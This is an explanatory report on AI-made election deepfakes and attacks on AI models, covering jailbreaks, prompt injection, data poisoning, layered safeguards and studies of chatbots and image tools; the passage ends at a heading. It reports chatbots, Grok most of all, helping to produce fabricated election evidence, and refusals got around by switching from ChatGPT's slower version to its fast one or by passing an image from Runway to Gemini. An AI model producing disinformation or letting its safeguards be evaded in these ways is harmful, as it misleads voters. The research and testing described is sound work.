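# Deepfake misinformation and the manipulation of AI models: why oversight falls short and what containment would take

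## What are deepfakes and model manipulation, and who is supposed to stop them?

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI that falsely appears to show real people, places or events. Adversarial manipulation is deliberate interference that makes an AI model behave in a way its provider or user did not intend. For example, the model may break its own rules, repeat a planted falsehood or follow a stranger's instructions. Both are misuses of generative AI, which produces text, pictures, sound and video. The companies that build the models, the online platforms where the results spread, regulators and courts are all supposed to limit these misuses. Observers disagree about how well they do so.

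### Fakes, errors and lies

The word "deepfake" is hard to define precisely because almost every picture online has been edited in some way. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) place edits on a scale. Cropping and colour correction change how a photograph looks but not what it depicts. Thinning out a crowd in a news picture changes the impression the event makes. At the far end of the scale, face swaps, voice cloning and video generated from a written description make people appear to say or do things they never did. Gazis and colleagues' working definition requires that the result be plausible enough to create a credible false impression of who did what, when or where, and that AI materially helped to make it. A phone call in a chief executive's cloned voice, telling the finance department to send money, meets both conditions. An old riot clip reposted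 with a false date may deceive just as many people, but it doesn't meet the AI condition.

Misinformation is any false or misleading claim in circulation, whatever the motive. One of Google's Gemini models produced misinformation, without anyone at Google meaning to deceive, when Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked it about Prince William and the mayor of London. The model correctly replied that there were no reports of a dispute between them, but then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

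Disinformation is misinformation that people spread with intent to deceive. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the stories, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Deepfakes and disinformation only partly overlap, since fraudsters and makers of non-consensual pornography also use deepfakes, and much disinformation is plain text.

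### From a request to a paragraph, a picture or a voice

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of raw internet text. Developers then train it further on example answers written by people and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This later training also teaches it to refuse certain requests. When someone uses a chatbot, the model continues one long run of text that contains the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents or web pages the software has fetched to help with the answer.

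Most current image generators use a process called diffusion. In training, developers add noise to real pictures little by little until only static remains, and the model learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the software starts from static and removes noise in stages, guided at each stage by the words of the request. An older design, the generative adversarial network, trains two networks in competition. One produces fakes while the other tries to tell them from real samples, and both improve as a result. Video is harder to generate than a still image because the shape of the face, the light and the movement of the lips must be consistent from frame to frame.

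Some voice generators resemble language models but predict pieces of encoded sound instead of text. Given a short sample of a speaker, they continue speaking in that voice. One such system, VALL-E, needed as little as three seconds of reference audio (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*).

These processes don't check whether the result is true or whether the person shown has agreed to it. Providers have to add those checks separately.

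### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from producing or doing what its provider forbids. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes one company's safeguards. Before release, OpenAI filters the training data to remove explicit material, among other things. Once the product is running, a language model compares each request with the company's policies and refuses the ones that break them. A separate monitoring model then inspects the text and any picture the user has uploaded, and inspects the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes more checks for video, including screening of prompts, output frames and audio transcripts.

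Filters check one request at a time, so providers also monitor accounts for repeated attempts. They can then ban a user who tries forty variations of the same forbidden request without banning someone who accidentally triggers a single refusal.

OpenAI tested its image safeguards with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. With the main model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the filters blocked another 21.9%, and 1.09% gave the user a forbidden image. For a companion model, the last figure was 1.41%. OpenAI ran the test itself and used automated labels that it admits may contain errors. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, while a real adversary can try again after a failure.

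Engineers call this layering defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the next one covers them. The layers help less if the holes line up. Suppose each of three filters misses one bad request in ten. If the misses are independent, one bad request in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same disguise fools every filter, close to one in ten does. Filters that are language models may well share blind spots with the model they guard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that attackers still succeed at a high rate despite progress by developers.

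All of this assumes that the provider runs the model. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or modify it themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that the provider's terms of service and usage logs do not carry over to downloaded copies, and that fairly light retraining can weaken or remove the model's refusals.

### Three ways to manipulate a deployed model

A deployed model is one in public or commercial use, together with the product around it. The vocabulary for attacks on such models comes largely from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can access. The March 2025 edition is the latest, and NIST still referred readers to it in a January 2026 notice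 (Federal Register, 2026).

Attackers may want to disable an AI service or extract private information from it. For misinformation, the more important aims are to make the model produce output that suits the attacker and to bypass the restrictions on its use.

An attacker's method depends on which parts of the system they can access. Anyone with an account can send requests, and a request that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid is called a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a request can bring these aims into conflict. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training does, so a model may correctly interpret a request in a form it was never trained to refuse.

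Other attackers reach the model indirectly, by hiding instructions in something it will read while working, such as a web page, document or email. This is prompt injection (NIST's term is "indirect prompt injection"). It works because the model receives instructions and data as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts should be followed as instructions. The victim is often the user, who asked for an honest summary and got one the attacker dictated. If the model is an agent, meaning that it can browse, send messages or run code on the user's behalf, the attacker may dictate its actions too.

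The remaining route is data poisoning. Developers collect training text and images from far more sources than they can vet, and an attacker who plants material among them can change how the finished model behaves. A relatively small share of the data may be enough, and the change can have no visible effect until a particular word or phrase appears in a request. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the planted samples may be very difficult to find in a large collection. Unlike a jailbreak, which ends with the conversation, poisoning affects the model until someone finds it and repairs the damage.

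The taxonomy also covers attackers who can alter the model itself, for instance by retraining an open-weight model until it no longer refuses requests. An attacker who runs a private copy has no provider to deceive, and the resulting fakes are no less convincing.

### Why the two problems belong together

Researchers tend to study deepfakes and model manipulation separately. The review *Emerging threats in AI* (2026) puts adversarial threats and disinformation under two of its nine headings, and Zhang and colleagues complain that research on AI-enabled influence operations contains little about attacks on models. In practice the two problems are connected, because someone who wants a fake that a commercial tool refuses to make can try to manipulate the tool. In *The Second AI Election*, Norden and Harris (2026) tested six popular models and found their election safeguards easy to bypass.

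Once a deepfake is online, a chatbot may repeat its claims as fact. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated a false accusation against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, that came from a likely AI-generated video. Jessica Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, argues that presenting the claim as an answer gave it an authority that a social media post lacks. The claim was new, and no authoritative rebuttal existed yet. Brandt calls this kind of gap a data void, a question with so little reliable material available that whoever publishes first supplies the answer.

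It is unclear whether the Russia-linked group behind the video was aiming at chatbots or merely benefited from them. If it wasn't aiming at them, a voter who asked the question still got the same false answer, but strictly speaking nobody manipulated the models, because manipulation has to be deliberate.

Chatbots probably don't usually behave this way. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The danger seems greatest in the first hours of a story, which is also when a fake about a candidate or a disaster has its effect.

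### Who is watching, and what they can see

The AI company is best placed to see how a fake is made. It can see the request, the output and the pattern of activity across an account, and it can refuse the request, block the output or ban the account. OpenAI caught the Iranian operatives this way, though legitimate outlets had already published some of their work. The company can see little of what happens after a user posts the file elsewhere, and nothing of what people do with a rival's product or a downloaded model.

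A platform such as X or Facebook can see who posted a video, how fast it is spreading and which accounts are promoting it, but not what anyone typed to produce it. It can label a post, limit its reach, delete it or suspend the account. More than 850,000 people had watched the Talarico video before X suspended the account that posted it.

Regulators mostly see what the law lets them demand, such as documentation, risk assessments and answers to complaints. They can set duties for a whole industry and, where a statute allows it, impose fines. The European Union has the fullest set of such laws. Its AI Act requires disclosure of some synthetic content, its Digital Services Act makes platforms manage systemic risks, and its data protection law covers the use of a person's face or voice. NIST has no comparable power, and companies may ignore its guidance.

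A court considers one dispute at a time, usually long after the event, and sees only the evidence that the parties bring. But its powers are the strongest of the four. It can order a removal, award damages, convict a defendant or strike down the regulator's rule. Unlike the other three, courts also have to guard against both forged evidence and false claims that genuine evidence is forged. As deepfakes become common, a person caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as AI, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

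These institutions respond to the two problems at different speeds. Zhang and colleagues observe that attacks on a system tend to prompt technical fixes, which a company can make alone. Responses to harms to people outside the system depend more on platform policy, legislation and cooperation between institutions, so delays in governance matter more there. By that reasoning, a company may patch a jailbreak long before a deepfake victim gets a remedy.

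### What would count as containment

A risk is contained if little harm gets through, someone corrects that harm in time, and someone is answerable for it. Zero harm is the wrong standard because no safeguard will stop every fake or every attack.

Measuring the harm requires knowing how many people try to make forbidden images and how many people see them, as well as how often the safeguards fail. OpenAI says its image tools produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, though The Next Web notes that nobody has independently audited that figure. If one request in 10,000 came from someone trying to make a forbidden political image, there would be 300,000 attempts a week. In OpenAI's tests, between 0.35% and 0.71% of political prompts got a forbidden image through, and at that rate the attempts would produce roughly 1,000 to 2,100 such images a week. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and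 outsiders have no good way to replace it with a real one. The images would also vary in how much harm they do. Most would probably reach hardly anyone, while a single video can reach hundreds of thousands of people in a day.

Speed matters because a correction helps only while people are still asking the question. One way to measure it is Full Fact's method, in which researchers put questions to chatbots, published an article debunking the false claim, and then asked again. Speed also matters when a platform takes down a post or a company repairs a weakness in its model. An election has a fixed deadline, so a court order that arrives a week after the vote is too late.

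Accountability is the hardest of these to establish when someone has used a model. The person who planted the instructions or wrote the request is the obvious culprit, but may be anonymous, abroad or working for a foreign government. The company that developed the model, the business that built a product on it and the platform that carried the result may also be responsible, but each can blame the others. If the model was downloaded, there may be no account or provider log, leaving an investigator with only the fake and whatever information the platform has about the person who posted it.

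## Will commercial AI tools make a political deepfake on request?

Commercial AI tools will usually make a political deepfake on request, whether it is a picture, a video or a voice. The same companies' chatbots do much better when someone only asks them to agree with a false claim. The fullest evidence on both points comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. It tested the main commercial tools between February and August 2026 and published the results as *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* It reran part of the test in October, weeks before the US midterm elections.

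### Asking a chatbot to agree

The researchers began with text. They used the biographies and social media feeds of election deniers to pose as people with similar views. They then tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, with familiar false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six rejected the claims and, Ahmed writes, kept doing so under pressure.

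This surprised Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, as he told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, he said, and other studies had found that they often adopt the user's view. In this study, they praised the user's patriotism but then presented the facts instead of agreeing, which Norden thinks works better on suspicious people than telling them they are idiots.

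The chatbots were less reliable on details. One in three answers had a factual error, one in three had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these problems. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing a single election worker wouldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links pointed to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

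This result may not generalise, because the conspiracy theories were old and American, and fact-checkers have been debunking them for years. Norden expects new conspiracy theories to reuse the same themes. That is plausible for claims about mail ballots, but it offers no reassurance about a new accusation against a particular candidate, like the one against Talarico. In Brazil, the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave false or misleading election information and recommended candidates, in breach of electoral law, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

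### Asking for fake evidence

The Brennan Center's researchers then asked the major chatbots how to make fabricated evidence for the same conspiracy theories as convincing as possible, and all of them helped. Next they asked for 100 ready-made prompts, to see whether one person could produce fakes in bulk. Most of the chatbots refused on the grounds that they would be helping to spread deceptive material, but Grok wrote all 100.

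The researchers then gave the prompts to tools that make images, video and audio. Every tool they tested produced convincing fakes. One image showed a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. A memo on official-looking federal letterhead reported millions of ineligible voters. Norden noticed that the tools often added details nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials.

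Norden reports that each tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which shows that every tool can do this but not how often an ordinary user would succeed. People are also making such pictures outside such tests. In June 2026, *This image of blue-haired ‘California voter’ is AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) debunked a picture of someone supposedly stuffing a California ballot box, almost exactly a scene from Norden's test.

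### Why text and pictures come out so differently

Ahmed finds the text results encouraging for images because they show that companies can deal with election falsehoods when they try, and thinks modest changes would achieve much of what is needed. That may be right, but the two tasks differ more than this suggests. When someone asks whether the voting machines were rigged, the truthful answer is also the helpful one, and the model was presumably trained on plenty of fact-checks on the subject. A picture of a person at a drop box contains no claim until somebody adds a caption. The same picture could illustrate a news story about fraud allegations or a lesson on misinformation, and the requests might be identical, so the safeguard may have no reliable way to tell what the user wants the picture for.

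The request for 100 prompts fits this explanation. It made the purpose obvious, and most chatbots refused. The individual prompts each described one scene and revealed much less about the purpose, and the media tools produced content for many of them.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the image tools, because the researchers asked for help making falsehoods in the media test but asked chatbots to endorse them in the text test. Chatbots look worse when the task is to produce text. All of them gave advice on making fakes convincing, and ChatGPT wrote the Iranian operatives' false news stories.

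### Refusals that come undone

Tools often complied only in part, drawing most of the scene but quietly leaving out the incriminating detail. When the researchers asked Runway, an image and video generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Gemini then put the ballots back. Runway's safeguards could not inspect the finished fake, and Google's had no record of the original request. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal is sometimes better. It would at least avoid giving the user a nearly finished picture.

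Safeguards could also differ between fast and slow versions of the same chatbot. Many products offer both, and the slower one often costs extra. In the first round of tests, the slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo. It offered one marked as fictional instead and refused to remove the label. The fast version removed it on request, so users could get around the refusal by switching versions. OpenAI had closed this gap by October.

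Grok's case was simpler, because there may have been no rule to get around. It told the researchers, "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence, but Norden found that the standing instructions published by Grok's developer, xAI, don't mention election disinformation either, though they forbid help with things like nuclear weapons and child sexual abuse material. In later runs Grok no longer gave this reason, but it still wrote the prompts. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, could find no clear election policy at xAI.

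### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

A voter who sees one of these pictures may ask a chatbot about it, so the researchers tested chatbots on their fakes. Most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. Some connected a fake to a real event or credited it to a real photographer. Such an answer is worse than none because it looks to the voter like independent confirmation.

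Since August 2, 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required AI companies to attach provenance data to the images their tools generate. A chatbot that reads this data doesn't have to rely on how the picture looks. Norden found that Gemini had started reading it after the law took effect, and that its answers were better and more cautious, acknowledging when the data was inconclusive. Most other chatbots weren't checking for the labels when Ahmed (2026) reported on a retest in early October in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*. Checking would help only to a degree, because one company's tool can't necessarily read another company's marks. Dedicated detection software works differently and should be judged separately.

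### What had changed by October

The October rerun repeated the spring image prompts on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one company. Their title somewhat overstates the result. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two tools made convincing fakes easier to create and the other three changed little.

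OpenAI was the company that improved. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, but in October it consistently answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. The fast version drew the Homeland Security memo as a cartoon, and the slower one refused to draw it at all. OpenAI explained the change in an October 20 update to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). ChatGPT now draws scenes of election interference, and scenes that might discourage voting, as stylised illustrations so that people are less likely to mistake them for documentary evidence. OpenAI also bans election interference in any visual style, as well as mass-produced campaign messages, including images and video. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that the company opened the war room a week after the update to watch for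 misuse.

By contrast, Google's Gemini produced more realistic fakes than it had in the spring, and they no longer carried a visible watermark. They still carried an invisible one, SynthID, which people could detect with the right tool but wouldn't notice while scrolling. In September, Google's vice president for trust and safety, Richardson (2026), wrote in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the company was "rolling out additional protections" against misleading election images. Judging by the retest, these protections either had not arrived or did not work.

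In April, Meta AI refused to make a fake draft executive order restricting mail voting, but it later produced one, with some of the text garbled. The election plan Meta published in February covers labelling AI content on its platforms, but Bernard found nothing in it about safeguards for Meta AI itself.

Other companies' policies are uneven. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, has specific election rules, as do Mistral and Snap. Microsoft made several commitments about political deepfakes before the 2024 election but seemed not to have updated them by June 2026. The issue doesn't arise for Anthropic, because its models don't generate images, video or audio.

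The Brennan Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published the study. Norden said in August that every company had been receptive so far. Two months later, one of them had visibly fixed the problem.

### Cartoon ballots, realistic candidates

Even that success looks narrower on inspection. On October 28, eight days after OpenAI announced the cartoons, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator produced pictures conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This seems to contradict the Brennan Center's finding and looks impossible to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, in which fewer than 1% of political prompts yielded a forbidden image.

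All three results can be true. OpenAI's cartoon rule covers election interference and attempts to discourage voting, and an invented picture of a candidate in an embarrassing situation doesn't fall under either. OpenAI also records a failure only when an image breaks its policy, while NewsGuard records one when the image supports a falsehood, so OpenAI's failure rate excludes misleading pictures that its policy allows. I would guess this difference explains most of the gap, although the prompts differed too.

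### What has changed since 2024

In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran an early version of this experiment for its report *Fake Image Factories*. Researchers put 40 prompts to Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator, and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. Midjourney produced it most often, in 65% of its runs. Three of the four tools produced misleading pictures of voters and ballots despite having policies against election disinformation (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024).

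In that test, all the tools were weak on scenes of voting fraud, but only some would make damaging pictures of candidates. In January 2024, OpenAI announced that its DALL·E generator would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril compared that promise with what the tools did before that year's EU elections and found that two of the largest providers were not keeping to measures they had announced. OpenAI loosened its image rules in 2025. When the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six generators that year to show fifteen public figures at a protest, ChatGPT agreed for about half of them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself*. Grok allowed anything, while OpenAI's video app, Sora, was highly restricted.

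In NewsGuard's 2024 test of 20 false news stories, DALL-E illustrated two, Midjourney nine and Grok sixteen. OpenAI's rate was 10% in that test and 80% in NewsGuard's later one. This difference doesn't establish that OpenAI's safeguards weakened, because the earlier stories were about major news in general and the later ones were about midterm candidates.

The fakes have improved. In August 2024, Grok's pictures of ballot-box stuffing still had garbled text and unnatural lighting, according to Michigan Public's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024). Norden now calls the text "super convincing". Better text matters most for forged documents such as government memos, which misspelt or nonsensical wording would give away.

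In February 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI and more than a dozen other firms pledged to detect and counter harmful election content, according to WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*, published a month later. By August 2026, Norden could no longer find the accord's website or any recent reporting on whether the companies had kept their pledge.

### The case for saying yes

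There are decent reasons not to block all of this. Satire needs recognisable politicians, and artists and film-makers need to be able to show crimes, including election crimes. News outlets use generated pictures too. The EconoTimes article about the October retest carried an image, labelled in its caption as AI-generated, of an election worker preparing a ballot scanner. A filter that refused anything resembling a polling station would have blocked it. The American right also accuses AI companies of building models that are biased against conservatives, and refusing to draw one politician but not another would invite more accusations. And a determined user can always turn to an open-weight model, though that takes more effort.

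OpenAI's cartoons are an attempt at compromise. The company argues that they leave room for illustration and social commentary. That seems right for most satire, since caricature was never photorealistic. Parody that depends on looking real does lose something. News illustration does too, although a visible mark would do it little harm.

Forged documents are harder to defend. A film's props department might want a Homeland Security memo, but it could probably use one marked as fictional, which is what the slower ChatGPT offered in the spring. The caption under the EconoTimes picture serves a similar purpose, but only if people who copy the picture include the caption.

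## Do deepfakes change what people believe or do?

Deepfakes can make people believe in events that never happened, and criminals have used them to steal large sums. There is much less evidence that they change votes. They also seem to make people more wary of genuine recordings, though a politician caught on video gains little by calling the video fake. Each effect needs its own evidence, because believing a fake video about a candidate may not change a person's vote, and a fraud can succeed by fooling one person once.

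### Believing in a scandal that never happened

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, reports a 2020 experiment with 5,750 Americans. Some participants watched a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, while others heard or read the same story. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake believed the scandal was real, but the audio and text versions fooled people about as often.

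Believing a video is also different from being persuaded by it. *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg et al., 2021) tested belief and persuasion separately with 72 political clips and 7,609 Americans. For each clip, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw neither. They were more likely to believe an event had happened if they watched it than if they read the transcript, but watching had much less effect on their attitudes and intentions. The difference in attitudes between video and transcript was no larger than the difference between transcript and neither.

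The two studies disagree about whether video is more believable than text, possibly because a fake news story looks more like evidence than a transcript does. Both studies are several years old, and deepfakes have improved a lot since. More people might believe one now, but better picture quality wouldn't obviously make a video more persuasive to someone who believes it's real.

The usual remedy is to tell viewers that a video is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026). In three experiments, each with a couple of hundred people, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. The researchers warned some of them beforehand that the video was a deepfake, and afterwards asked all of them whether the person was guilty. The warning somewhat reduced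 the confession's influence, but many participants who received it still relied on the confession, including some who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake.

Psychologists had already found that people keep relying on written information after learning it is false. The new result suggests that an accurate label can fail to fully undo a deepfake's influence, even on viewers who notice and believe the label, which is a problem for laws that rely on labels. The result may overstate the problem for elections, because participants had little information besides the video, whereas voters usually already know something about a prominent candidate.

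### How many advertisements, and how many were deceptive?

American campaigns used AI far more in 2026 than in any earlier election. By late May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks US political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 by September 4, with spending just under $80 million. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported an October count of 220 advertisements and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Nine days after the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a final figure of $187 million and reported that Republican-affiliated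 groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

These totals probably understate the use of AI and overstate deception. The project finds advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own staff's viewing. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz explained that staff catch obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash, but miss subtler uses. If the subtler uses are also more deceptive, the count leaves out the advertisements that matter most. Some of the growth since 2024 may also come from people looking harder.

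However, the count includes anything made or enhanced with AI, and much of it was openly absurd. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes a Kentucky advertisement that showed Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, in a "throuple" with two left-wing Democrats, holding hands and checking into a hotel. Massie's supporters responded by depicting an elephant with Donald Trump's hair. In Georgia, a candidate for governor showed rivals firing guns into the air and fighting with padded sticks. Few viewers can have mistaken any of this for news footage, although an absurd scene may still affect how they see the person in it.

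Other advertisements were closer to the line between satire and deception. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, examined six that a group called Citizens for Sanity released over several days to mock James Talarico. They showed a lifelike Talarico making embarrassing declarations about race and masculinity. These were domestic attack ads, separate from the Russia-linked video. Viewers who don't know the candidate's real views might mistake the satire for things he actually said.

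In the September count, 69% of the advertisements had no AI disclaimer. These accounted for 78% of the spending, so the average undisclosed advertisement had about 60% more spent on it than the average disclosed one. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that the share without a disclosure was above 70% in October. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), two of the project's directors, point to the patchwork of state laws.

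In May, the AI advertisements accounted for roughly 1% of the project's total of nearly $2 billion for the cycle, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same outlets. The dollar figures are estimates of what it cost to run the advertisements, and making them presumably cost less.

### From advertisements to votes

Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral impact was yet to be seen. It may remain unknown, because campaigns spend most where the race is close, and voters there also see dozens of other ads. A simple comparison of places with and without AI ads would therefore provide very little evidence of their effect.

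Experiments on ordinary political advertisements give a rough idea of how much deepfakes might persuade people. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people. Seeing an advertisement raised support for the candidate it favoured by an average of 0.7 percentage points. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 49 field experiments. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on how people vote in a general election is zero.

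If an AI advertisement worked as well as Coppock and colleagues' average one, it would move about 700 of every 100,000 voters who saw it, before the other side's advertisements moved some of them back. That could decide a very close race. An expert interviewed for *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) said that "a stadium full of people" would settle that year's presidential election. But these experiments didn't test invented scandals. A convincing fake gives voters what looks like new information about a candidate, so it could have a larger effect than the usual praise or attack.

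The best-known possible example is Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. Two days before the vote, an audio clip spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, who led the pro-NATO party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* explains that the timing made the clip harder to correct, because Slovakia requires media and politicians to stay silent about the election for 48 hours before the vote. In addition, Meta's rule on manipulated media covered video but not audio.

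Thousands of people shared the clip, but nobody knows how many changed their vote because of it. Brookings writes that the interference "upended" the election, but its evidence concerns how widely the clip spread. Šimečka's party finished about five percentage points behind the winner, a large gap for one clip to have caused. The case is weak evidence that a fake can decide an election, and much better evidence that a fake can spread faster than a correction.

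### Doubting what is real

Deepfakes may harm even people who don't believe them. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. Some saw only a deceptive excerpt, while others saw the full version, which reveals the trick. Only about one in six of those who saw an excerpt were fooled, but more than a third were unsure whether it was real, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the full version. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

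Warnings can add to the problem. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them identify fake political videos and made them more likely to disbelieve real ones. That warning was general, whereas Clark and Lewandowsky warned people about the particular video they were going to see. A specific warning doesn't cast suspicion on everything else, but somebody has to identify the fake first.

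This suspicion makes the liar's dividend possible. A few days before the first round of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, recordings appeared in which Carlos Melconian, candidate Patricia Bullrich's choice for economy minister, seemed to offer government jobs in exchange for sex. Bullrich suggested that the recordings were AI-generated. Melconian never clearly denied that they were genuine, and Brookings could not establish whether they were. In August 2024, Trump used a variation on the tactic by claiming that Kamala Harris had faked a photograph of a rally crowd with AI. Jackson and Conroy point out that he was denying an opponent's popularity rather than escaping blame. Thousands of people had attended the rally and journalists had their own pictures, so the claim was easy to disprove.

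In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling a real scandal misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician and then read an invented response, in which the politician called the story misinformation, apologised or said nothing.

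When people had read about a politician's scandal, the politician gained support by claiming it was fake, including among supporters of other parties. This worked better than silence or an apology, but it largely failed when people had seen the scandal on video. The claim didn't lower people's general trust in the media.

Video was still strong evidence in the experiment, but the researchers collected their data before convincing video generators were widely available. A voter who now often sees AI-made politicians in commercials has much better reason to doubt a recording, so video might now be weaker evidence. Until someone repeats the experiment, the claim that deepfakes let politicians escape video evidence is plausible but goes beyond the data.

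Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that people may rationally start to discount all digital evidence. Newsrooms, courts and companies would then have to spend more on establishing what happened, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax". Ferrara argues for this cost but does not measure it. Experiments on individual viewers would miss it, because an organisation pays for the checking even when the recording turns out to be genuine.

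### The case that demand is the limit

Some researchers think the concern is overblown. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that there was already far more misinformation online than anyone could read, and that most people see little of it. A small minority consume most of it, because it fits what they already think. Producing more doesn't increase the number of these people or the time they have for it. Better quality also makes little difference, because people accept or reject a picture based on whether they want to believe the story, however crude or convincing the picture is.

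Evidence up to 2024 suggests that most misinformation did not depend on AI. A video from 2020 that made Nancy Pelosi seem drunk spread quickly, though it was crudely altered without generative AI. Brookings looked at more than 300,000 Community Notes, the corrections that X users write for misleading posts, and found AI-related terms in little more than 1% of them. The same terms appeared in 6% of about 1,300 claims that PolitiFact had rated false. Both figures are probably undercounts, but the true shares were probably still small. In August 2024, Microsoft's threat analysts noted that many of the foreign operatives who had tried AI had gone back to simple edits and false captions.

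Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for instance, had used AI for translation. They judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced something similar without AI at little cost. The cases came from a collection compiled by the magazine *WIRED*, so they show how people used the deepfakes that reporters noticed, not how common deepfakes were.

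### Where that argument runs into trouble

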